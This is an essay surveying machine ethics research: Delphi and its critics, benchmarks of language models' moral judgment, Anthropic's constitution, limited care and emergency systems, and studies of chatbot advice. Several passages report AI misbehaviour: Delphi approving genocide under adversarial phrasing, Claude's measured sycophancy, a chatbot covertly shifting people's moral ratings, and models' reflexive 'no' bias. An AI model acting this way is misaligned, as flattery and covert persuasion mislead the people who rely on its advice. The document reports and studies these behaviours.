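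GPT-4 scored 79.5% overall. The researchers took this as a sign that general language models need explicit moral teaching, but the comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on items of the same kind, while GPT-4 had seen no examples. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when it was given 30 examples. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data, or about 1,400 items, so most of what it needed must already have been in the language model it started from.

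### What Delphi got wrong

The public put more than four million questions to Delphi, and many people tried to get it to make mistakes. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an expanded version of the researchers' first report, lists some of the failures. Delphi rated genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". It judged practising the drums okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat cruel if done in secret, but okay if others did not see it.

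Someone who is a little worse than average at moral judgment would not make these mistakes. A person who can tell that it is wrong to kill a bear to please a child does not need to consider whether creating jobs would justify genocide. The researchers suggested that the verdict had been influenced by cheerful phrases that usually accompany good actions. An accuracy score hides how serious such mistakes are, because it gives approval of genocide the same weight as a wrong answer about table manners.

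They also tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 groups. It failed to affirm 1.3% of the more than 8,000 statements, most often those about poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the rights, failures fell to 0.2%. Some of the failures under the original wording may therefore have been accurate descriptions of the world. If a statement says that homeless people have a right to own property, a network could disagree because the right is often ignored.

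By 2025 the researchers had roughly halved Delphi's failures on human rights by training it further on corrected answers to the public's questions. They had also built a hybrid version that splits a situation into parts, compares Delphi's verdicts on the parts with ten general rules, such as the rule against killing, and looks for the most consistent answer. This version scored 3.7 points higher on morally extreme questions written to fool Delphi and 2.0 points lower on ordinary ones. The added rules helped with questions about genocide, but someone first had to know that killing matters more than jobs.

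### Delphi's critics

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues called any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared within a month of Delphi's release, and the Delphi team replied to it.

Some objections concern the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgment. Jiang and colleagues later defended the breadth of their data by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. This is a fair answer for matters of convention, such as wearing a miniskirt to a funeral, but it doesn't cover medical questions like allergies.

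A more important dispute is over what Delphi was for. The team described it as a summary of what people think, and said they did not endorse its verdicts. Talat and colleagues replied that a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how things ought to be, so a machine that produces one cannot avoid promoting norms. In the expanded report, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which publishes the moral opinions of thousands of people without endorsing them.

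The comparison with a survey is good in principle, but it does not fit the program people used. A survey reports what share of Americans consider something wrong, while Delphi's output was simply "It's wrong". The team could have removed much of the confusion by having it return "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", perhaps with an estimate of how many would disagree.

Talat and colleagues also rejected averaging moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very close, and a scale can confirm it. An average of moral opinions can't be checked this way, and the majority may be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma people. The Delphi team suggested, without committing itself, that someone who believes in objective moral truth could treat the verdicts like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. This approach fails when people share a prejudice,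 as does Condorcet's argument for majorities.

The critics were less convincing when they argued that conflicting judgments cannot be a basis for a moral system. Philosophers usually start with intuitions that conflict, then revise both the intuitions and their principles until they fit together. As the team pointed out, the result can be consistent even if the starting judgments are not. But they admitted that Delphi, which only predicts a verdict, does not carry out this revision.

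The objection about accountability is harder to answer. If a crowdworker makes a bad judgment, others can ask for a reason and argue about it. Delphi combines many people's judgments into a new verdict that none of them gave or can defend. Talat and colleagues think that societies improve their morality through such arguments, as they did over slavery, and that automating the verdicts would cut the arguments short. The Delphi team agreed that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority, but the critics also worried about how people would use its successors.

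Allen and Brett Karlan, a philosopher who worked with him at Pittsburgh, were more concerned about the team's methods. In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they reported that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents but wasteful to spend $15 billion. An early version had also condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. They thought anyone who remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages in 2016, should have expected trouble.

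They also complained that the team had dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of work on combining principles with learning. The 2025 paper partly addresses these complaints. It discusses the older work, includes the hybrid version, and has the philosopher Regina Rini and the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine among its authors. Allen's main point still holds in a modified form, because the hybrid's rules corrected some of the errors learning alone had left.

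### General language models and human ratings

Delphi was out of date before its makers published their 2025 paper. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that people once thought a moral machine would need either a programmed theory or some special way of learning values. Instead, companies trained language models on vast amounts of text, then trained them further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The models turned out to have a good deal of moral skill, though nobody had built them mainly for that.

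An early measure of this skill was how closely language models' moral ratings matched people's. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, out of a maximum of 1. But correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate four actions −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a machine rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, although the machine condemns the bad actions twice as strongly. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues raised this kind of objection about ChatGPT in 2025 and found that its agreement with people looked much weaker by other measures.

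Sarah Schröder and colleagues found a different weakness in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took descriptions of actions from earlier studies and changed a word or two, which altered the meaning but left the wording much the same. In one case, cutting off an old man's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. People's ratings changed a great deal, but the models' ratings changed much less, even those of Centaur, which other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments.

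Dancy would have chosen this test. A model can agree with people about hundreds of familiar actions because it has absorbed what they usually say about them, and still miss the detail that makes a new action different. However, Schröder and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. They also wanted to know whether models could replace human participants in experiments, which requires closer agreement with people than giving decent advice does.

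### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. They chose 500 short cases from ETHICS, a collection that Delphi's makers had also used, and collected new judgments on each case from three people. The models matched the majority judgment 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

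The researchers also asked the people and the models to choose their reasons from a fixed list. In one case, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. But two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked the case as morally wrong.

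If the driver had said instead that the car was borrowed, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be no theft to condemn. A machine that had rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept the second. Across the cases about excuses, the three models chose "morally wrong" as the main reason 57% of the time, while people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%. People also mentioned promises more often than the models did.

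The difference is smaller than the paper's title suggests, because people also disagree with each other about reasons. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' selections by dividing the number of reasons both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and disrespect, and another picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. For the moral principles in the cases about excuses, the average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. Between two of the leading models, it was 0.478.

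On this measure, a model's grounds differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's would. The models' agreement with one another may matter more in practice, because a hospital that consulted three of them would get something closer to one opinion repeated than to three independent ones. There were also only five human judges, all Central European, and the grounds a model selects may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge.

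### Advice beside an ethicist's

Most people who consult a language model want advice rather than a rating. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in The New York Times. Americans who read both Appiah's answers and the model's rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

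The readers had no way to check which advice was correct, and presumably judged it by how well it was argued and whether they agreed. A model that has learned to write what people like will do well on such a test. The researchers who described "moral ventriloquism" found that these models are particularly good at writing fine moral language. The result is still striking. Appiah's readers cannot check his answers either, and they mostly trust him because his reasons seem good.

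*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) reported less favorable results. It compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with representative samples of Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas between the agent's own interest and the common good. They were also more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing when good consequences conflicted with a moral rule.

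Most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people did not share. If a doctor asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, such a model may answer no. If she then asks whether she should keep quiet about it, the model may answer no again, which means it has advised her both to report the mistake and not to report it. People can be too cautious, but very few would reverse their advice because the question was reworded.

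The team found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They then compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably came from this training. This is encouraging in one way, because they traced a moral error to a stage of training without explaining human moral judgment, and a company could test for the error and try to remove it.

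Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced all of them, so the result may not apply to current models. But irrelevant influences still affected models in 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found that emotional details with no bearing on a case could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

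### Marking the reasoning

Daniel Kilov and colleagues called for tests in which a model must find the relevant features for itself, and they ran some. On standard written dilemmas, models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people. Good performance on standard dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge well when nobody has removed the irrelevant facts.

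MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, scores the analysis in an answer rather than the verdict. Philosophers wrote and weighted 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, such as points that a good answer should consider. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. Strong models scored roughly 60% to 75%, which seemed disappointing.

Zhu and Lazar argued that the test had underrated the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, but the models had written essays, and a sensible essay does not mention everything. So they asked the models to write lists too. Those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' essays.

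The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that models missed, a model still listed about five criteria per dilemma that the philosophers had not, and missed about two of theirs. Many of the model's extra criteria concern how to write a good answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, rather than what matters morally. On consequences and on the duties of particular roles, the model and the philosophers each listed about the same number of criteria that the other had missed.

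The philosophers' instructions said that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar then checked the 11,450 criteria and judged that 44% broke this rule. After those were rewritten, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The table gives the scores of six of the 13 models.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
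| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

It is a little odd to let models rewrite an exam that models then pass. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both also took the test. Neither gained much more than the other models, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the gains. But vaguer criteria are easier to meet, and the philosophers may have had good reason to make some of theirs demanding.

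Gemma 3 4B's score is more puzzling, because the model is small enough to run on a laptop and did almost as well as GPT-5.4. Either this kind of moral analysis is easy, or the test cannot distinguish an adequate analysis from an excellent one. As Zhu and Lazar admit, no human philosopher took the test, so nobody knows whether 89 is a good mark. They also say that such scores do not show whether a model's final recommendation follows from its analysis.

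Newer models do not clearly do better here. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the older Claude Sonnet 4 by a wide margin, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these studies covers the stronger models the companies have released since. The newest models are unlikely to be worse at finding relevant considerations, but researchers will have to test each new release to see whether it is less easily swayed by irrelevant ones.

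A model may be able to name a consideration when someone asks for a complete list, yet leave it out when it gives advice in an essay. The list shows a theorist that the model has the knowledge, but a worried daughter who asks what to do about her father's treatment can use only what the advice includes.

### Google DeepMind on moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to say what would count as better evidence. Their *Nature* paper, "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (2026), proposes tests that a mere imitation should fail. They describe the difficulty of telling an imitation from the real thing as the facsimile problem. The other two difficulties they describe are that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once and that a model's users around the world include people who reasonably disagree.

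To address the facsimile problem, they propose using cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data and that misleadingly resemble a familiar case. One example is a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. People may have several worries about this, but incest should not be one of them. If a model objects to incest, it has probably reacted to the words about fathers, sons and reproduction.

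Like the search for KataGo's blind spot, this can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because it tests the model only on traps somebody thought of. It is still sensible, since people learn to trust one another's judgment in much the same way.

Researchers can at least examine a machine's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites work in which researchers used a simple formula to read moral categories from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers, though nobody had trained the model specifically to form these categories. This resembles what Guarini found in his tiny network, where killing and self-defence pushed cases in opposite directions. The finding does not yet show that the model uses the categories to reach its verdicts, since information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

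### Claude's constitution and Dancy's advice

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values the company wants them to have. Anthropic uses it in training. The company says it generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment" to strict rules and decision procedures, and that it tries to explain the rules it does impose.

According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rules fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when someone follows them rigidly. They may also teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses their feelings, even when it wouldn't help, Claude might learn more generally to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. The constitution also emphasizes ethical practice over theory, and points out that many people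 with no interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely.

This is very close to Dancy's 2011 advice to Allen to aim for wise responses rather than obedience to principles. But Anthropic's second reason is new. Dancy objected to rules because they misdescribe human competence, while Anthropic worries about what a particular kind of network will infer from them. Someone could reject particularism and still accept Anthropic's reason.

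The constitution also contains rules that Dancy did not ask for. For example, Claude must never help anyone create weapons capable of mass casualties, however persuasive the argument. Anthropic admits that such a constraint might be wrong in some situation, but keeps it because errors would be so harmful and because people would otherwise have a reason to keep trying to talk Claude out of it. A particularist need not object to these rules, because they are safeguards and not a theory of what makes actions right. They serve a similar purpose to operational morality, although Anthropic has to train Claude to keep them and cannot wire them in like a breathalyser.

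Anthropic departs further from Dancy in wanting Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own wider ethical judgment. Claude may disagree openly, but it should not undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, perhaps including the model. A virtuous person would not normally defer in this way, but others can examine that person's history. Anthropic does not think it can yet verify a model's values well enough to do without the precaution.

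The constitution states what Anthropic hopes for and is not evidence that Claude has good judgment. To find out whether cultivated judgment works better than rules, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models, some with each approach, and compare them on unfamiliar cases. None of the tests of Claude described above made this comparison.

### Good verdicts without an explanation

The pessimists' first premise, that a skill must be understood before it can be built, has held up poorly. Engineers have built machines that usually give acceptable moral verdicts and often give good reasons for them, although psychologists still disagree about how people make moral judgments. A pessimist can reply that the machines produce verdicts without really judging. That may be true, but then the premise no longer predicts what engineers can make a machine do, and that prediction was the reason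 to take it seriously.

The pessimists' weaker claim, that we cannot tell when such a machine will go wrong, is more convincing. Delphi judged the bear cases well but then approved of genocide, which nobody had predicted from its accuracy. To address this problem, researchers mainly need to understand the machines. A complete account of human moral judgment might not reveal a language model's weaknesses, just as a complete account of Lee Sedol's thinking would not have revealed KataGo's.

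Allen was right that methods which do not capture human judgment could still produce something serviceable, and he was more cautious than he needed to be. But he also answered the charge of science fiction by appealing to what we know about human judgment, and this knowledge played little part in the systems that were later built. Delphi's makers did not have to choose between Mikhail's theory and Greene's. They used a huge number of other people's verdicts, and the companies used an even larger amount of other people's writing. These contain a great deal of normative knowledge, mixed with prejudice, and the engineers did not have to extract it or even know what it was. Their success shows that Allen's project was more than a hope, but it does not show that he was right about how much we know about human judgment.

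Dancy has more reason to be pleased, since networks did learn from cases, and engineers can copy what one network has learned into another. But given the results on reworded scenarios, networks may not yet have learned the part he cared about most. Neither he nor Allen foresaw how general the machines would be. Allen had defended limited systems, but people can ask a language model about anything.

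## Do limited systems stay limited?

Allen's case for building moral machines depended on keeping them limited, because people need to know only a little about moral judgment to build a machine that exercises little of it. General assistants have no such limits, and even a machine with one narrow job may exercise more moral judgment than its designers intended. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought people could prevent this by never giving the machine tasks that require moral judgment.

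### Corti and the ambulance

They distinguished between being in a morally charged situation and being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation because it could hurt somebody frail. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example was Corti, an AI system that analyses emergency phone calls. It looks for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that are linked to heart attacks, and shows the operator the result. A life may depend on this, but the operator decides what to do and is fully responsible.

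Machine ethicists had said that moral machines were inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a hospital machine with no moral role, like the coffee machine, needs no moral reasoning. When a machine does have a moral role, they argued, somebody chose to give it that role and could have chosen otherwise.

In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa answered that Corti does not test this because it only advises. A real test would be an emergency service with no human operators, where a machine had to do all their work. Fossa thinks that if a task requires moral agency when people do it, anyone who automates it completely also gives the machine a moral role, whether or not they mean to. They could program the machine to stop whenever a moral question came up, but then it would not work on its own and fewer people would want it.

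Alejandro Rosas thought that Corti might one day send ambulances by itself without any moral reasoning, once it could recognise a heart attack as reliably as a person. Like a cash machine, it would follow a simple rule, sending help if the caller is in danger. This works while there are enough ambulances. If two people collapse at once and only one ambulance is free, a rule written for one caller at a time does not settle who gets it. The designers could add a rule for that case, but only if they anticipated it.

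Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept most of this and conclude that nobody should automate the whole service. Their distinction is useful to anyone who has that choice, but it may not last in practice. An operator who has seen Corti get a hundred calls right may stop forming her own opinion about the next one. The machine would then be making the decision, although nobody had chosen to let it.

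### A car that will not start

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also imagined a couple who are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine will not start.

A fixed safeguard like this needs only one measurement. It fails this woman, but it also stops many drivers who have no such excuse. Adam Poulsen would keep the device as it is, because he argues that it is there for everyone's safety and that a breathalyser with moral discretion might have to choose between two harmful options.

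Formosa and Ryan ask whether a car that cannot consider her situation is better than one that can. But a car with limited moral abilities would first have to find out about the violence. If it had an emergency button, it could call the police, record that she had overridden the lock, and let her drive slowly to the nearest police station. This takes little normative knowledge, since most people would probably agree that escaping an attack justifies a short, slow drive if there is no other way out. The facts are harder to establish, because the man could press the same button in his own car to chase her, and his explanation might sound just as good as hers.

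A neighbour could hear the shouting and see which of them was frightened. He could also drive her away, or let her in and lock the door, without having to explain how he had judged the situation. His advantage over the car is mostly that he can perceive and do more, so an engineer who wanted to help the woman might do better to connect the car to the police than to improve its moral reasoning.

### A fourth glass of wine

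A care robot has more time to decide what to do when its elderly owner asks for a fourth glass of wine. A fixed safeguard could count the glasses and stop the robot at three, which only requires someone to choose the number. Designers could also leave the safeguard out. Erica Neely compares such a robot to the grabbers people use to reach high shelves, which pick up a syringe of heroin as readily as a sock. She thinks the robot should bring the wine if it is only there as an extra pair of hands.

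A robot that looks after someone's health needs to know more. Neely argues that a person who has agreed to have such a robot has agreed in advance to a little paternalism, so the robot should probably refuse. But patients are also allowed to withdraw from treatment, and he may have changed his mind since he agreed. A limited system would therefore need to know about his medication, his doctor's instructions, and whether he still wants its help. Engineers can enter the first two in advance, but the robot has to find out the third by talking to him.

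Formosa and Ryan think a human relative would usually fetch the wine, because we do not normally overrule people's choices for the sake of their health, though it would depend on how drunk the person was, among other things. They add that EthEl, the Andersons' robot for patients who refuse medicine, may be better placed to decide than many relatives, who often do not know the relevant ethical principles or how to weigh them. This is plausible for medicine, but with the wine, a daughter has the advantage of knowing her father. She can tell whether four glasses is normal for him, and she can ask him what is wrong.

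The limited system is easier to defend here than in the car, because a mistake about one glass of wine is rarely serious and a robot that is unsure can ask a question or call someone. But it is harder to keep the system limited. The man may next ask the robot to order another case of wine and not to tell his daughter. A robot built to weigh health against independence then has to deal with a question about honesty.

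### Boxes, wisdom and trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such machines work. They point out that AlphaGo's unpredictable moves harm nobody because it only plays Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". Formosa and Ryan explain it with the example of a dishwasher, which washes dishes inside a box and so cannot hit anyone in the kitchen. To envelop an AI system, people must know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Driverless cars would need zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

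Formosa and Ryan object that these zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that a person or an animal could still get in. The difficulty is worse for a care robot, because the patient has to be inside the zone with it.

Mark Coeckelbergh doubted on the 2011 forum that limits would help even then. He argued that responding to the morally relevant features of a situation means thinking about what it would be wise to do, which seems to be part of full human judgment. Many philosophers think such judgment requires consciousness, and Coeckelbergh thought emotions were probably necessary too. If he is right, engineers cannot separate a small part of morality and build only that, so they should leave the judgment to people, preferably wise ones, and stay with operational morality.

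The Andersons' medical adviser is some evidence against this, since it combined a few moral considerations sensibly without feeling anything, although a health worker had to identify them first. Language models can now identify many of the relevant considerations themselves, so more of moral judgment seems to be separable from feeling than Coeckelbergh expected. He could still insist on supervision, because moral judgment without feeling may not be reliable.

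Coeckelbergh also feared that people would trust and rely on machines that seemed moral but often failed to act wisely. He was not very worried about deception by robots in itself. Allen conceded that we may be misled, but suspected that this would not cause "as much chagrin" as Coeckelbergh imagined. On supervision, Allen answered that the market might remove it anyway.

### Assistants without a domain

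The market has since moved far in the direction Allen suggested. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. They can ask its chatbot about anything and usually get the answer directly, whereas Corti's output goes through a human operator. In December 2026 OpenAI offered its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to a Fortune report that month, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through accounts the user has connected. The man who wants more wine could have a Dot order it, and although he could still supervise the agent, he presumably got it to avoid having to do so.

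Neely and Rosas both argued in 2019 that limits on a machine's domain would stop working once machines had general knowledge. Rosas thought that a machine able to learn any kind of fact and move about freely would have to learn that harm is bad, because otherwise it would protect only itself. Today's assistants mostly do not move about, but moral questions come up in every domain where people use them.

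Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude's users are not typical of chatbot users. But if each of OpenAI's users had one conversation a week and the same share asked for guidance, that would be about 72 million people a week.

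Few people seeking guidance seem to ask about ethics as such. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of the conversations about guidance, and five other domains, including ethics, made up most of the rest. However, Anthropic classified each conversation by its main topic, so the moral question of whether to put one's mother in a home may well appear under health or relationships. A company therefore could not keep its assistant from handling moral questions by blocking questions about ethics as such.

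The woman with the breathalyser might also ask her phone what to do. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* describes how people consult language models about stalking and domestic violence, and argues that an answer must be correct, fit the person's situation, and lead to actions that are safe and feasible. Telling her to change her passwords is normally good advice, but it could be dangerous if the man would notice.

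Anthropic looked for a more common fault, sycophancy, or agreeing with people too readily or praising them too much. Its automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also sycophantic more often when people argued with it (18%) than when they did not (9%).

A model that is given only one side of a quarrel and agrees that the other person is to blame is a poor moral adviser, even if it can state every relevant principle. Anthropic trained later models on invented conversations of this kind. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic graded the responses with another of its own models, and much else had changed between versions, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

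### What the advice does to people

Whether misplaced trust matters depends partly on whether people act on what they hear. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British participants. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was still above 60% when the stakes were high.

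This is less alarming given that 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. All the figures are also self-reported. But the participants knew that the advice came from a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. This counts against the view that a machine has no moral role as long as it only advises.

*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews newer work, including an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. It also cites evidence that sycophantic advice can change how people feel about their relationships. Checking the reasons is a sensible defence against a clumsy adviser, but it works less well against a fluent one that has heard only the user's side.

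A chatbot can also change people's moral judgments directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral matters. On a nine-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for a more lenient one. The changes remained two weeks later. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably did not notice that one was trying to persuade them.

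The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed towards the middle. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something again. The control condition mixed high and low ratings together, so these shifts could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation, but a better design would have had the chatbot push some people towards the extremes. The experiment also shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, which is different from what happens when a user asks for advice.

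### The states' complaints

In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT's agreeable and engaging design encourages users to trust it, and that it can then reinforce dangerous beliefs and give harmful medical advice (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). This is close to Coeckelbergh's fear about robots that seem moral, although the states are complaining about a chatbot that seems friendly.

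OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports. It also offered to work with the states on realistic policies for the whole industry. In August it had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states answer that extra safeguards do not show the product is now safe enough.

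Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged these people to seek real-world support. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can encourage someone to seek support and still answer their other questions.

The states have yet to prove their allegations. Among more than a billion users, some will come to harm after using a chatbot even if it never makes anyone worse off, so a list of tragedies cannot show how dangerous it is. But Allen's guess that misplaced trust would cause little chagrin seems too optimistic.

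### Who has to prove what

Allen wanted a detailed case about the risks before he would give up on limited systems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted machine ethicists to give good reasons for building such systems, and told them "the ball is in your court". If each side may wait for the other to make its case, whoever is already doing what they want can carry on, which meant the researchers in 2011 and means the companies now.

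It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever exposes other people to risk. A researcher who tests a robot in a laboratory exposes hardly anyone, so a critic who wants to stop the work should explain why. A company that puts the same robot in a million homes should have to show that it is good enough, as drug companies do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium only on sales, so they could accept this division. Allen's demand is a reasonable defence of research, but it favours sellers too much.

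To meet the critics' demand, researchers would have to show that moral evaluation adds something useful in a particular job. For a care robot, they could randomly assign patients to a robot with fixed rules, a robot that can weigh health against independence, or the usual human help, and then compare missed medicines, unwanted interference and how often a nurse had to step in. It would not be enough for the second robot to give better answers to written dilemmas. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of roughly this kind, in which American students used a purpose-built well-being chatbot for six weeks. The researchers tested whether it improved well-being, prevented a decline, or did both.

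General assistants have not met this demand for personal advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, talking about a personal problem did no more lasting good than talking about hobbies. That was only one conversation, with a model that newer ones have since surpassed, and some people may have benefited greatly even though the average did not change.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a benefit. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients randomly given access to a health chatbot were afterwards less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. It attributed the direction of these changes to defensive guardrails from the AI's training, but did not say whether patients were better or worse off overall. If the doctors were prescribing too much, less obedience might be an improvement. The effects of a fixed safeguard had apparently spread beyond the chatbot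 to patients' dealings with their human doctors.

Assessing Allen's demand requires different evidence about how often these systems cause serious harm, to whom, and whether better limits would prevent it. Luettgau and colleagues found that 22 of their 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply if a filter had not caught it. But a trial of this size can easily miss rare disasters. Even if none of 2,302 people came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 770, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of people. Among a billion users, that would be 1.3 million people. Luettgau and colleagues also deliberately avoided people in crisis, who may be in the most danger.

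A detailed case about rare harms therefore has to come from records of ordinary use, most of which the companies hold. Miller (2026), in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, reported that attorneys general were demanding internal documents from OpenAI on subjects including the safety of minors. Laboratory tests can help explain the failures. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping a moral conflict the same while changing how someone tells the story and how they ask for a verdict. If the verdict changes too, a user who tells the story in her own favour may get the answer she wants.

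Both sides also need to know what people would have done without the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins compared Corti with a trained operator who was already on the phone. Anthropic found people who said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and some questions were about medication doses and infant care. An answer worse than a doctor's may still be better than a guess. Anthropic cannot tell from its transcripts whom these people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed their minds, and it suggests interviewing them afterwards.
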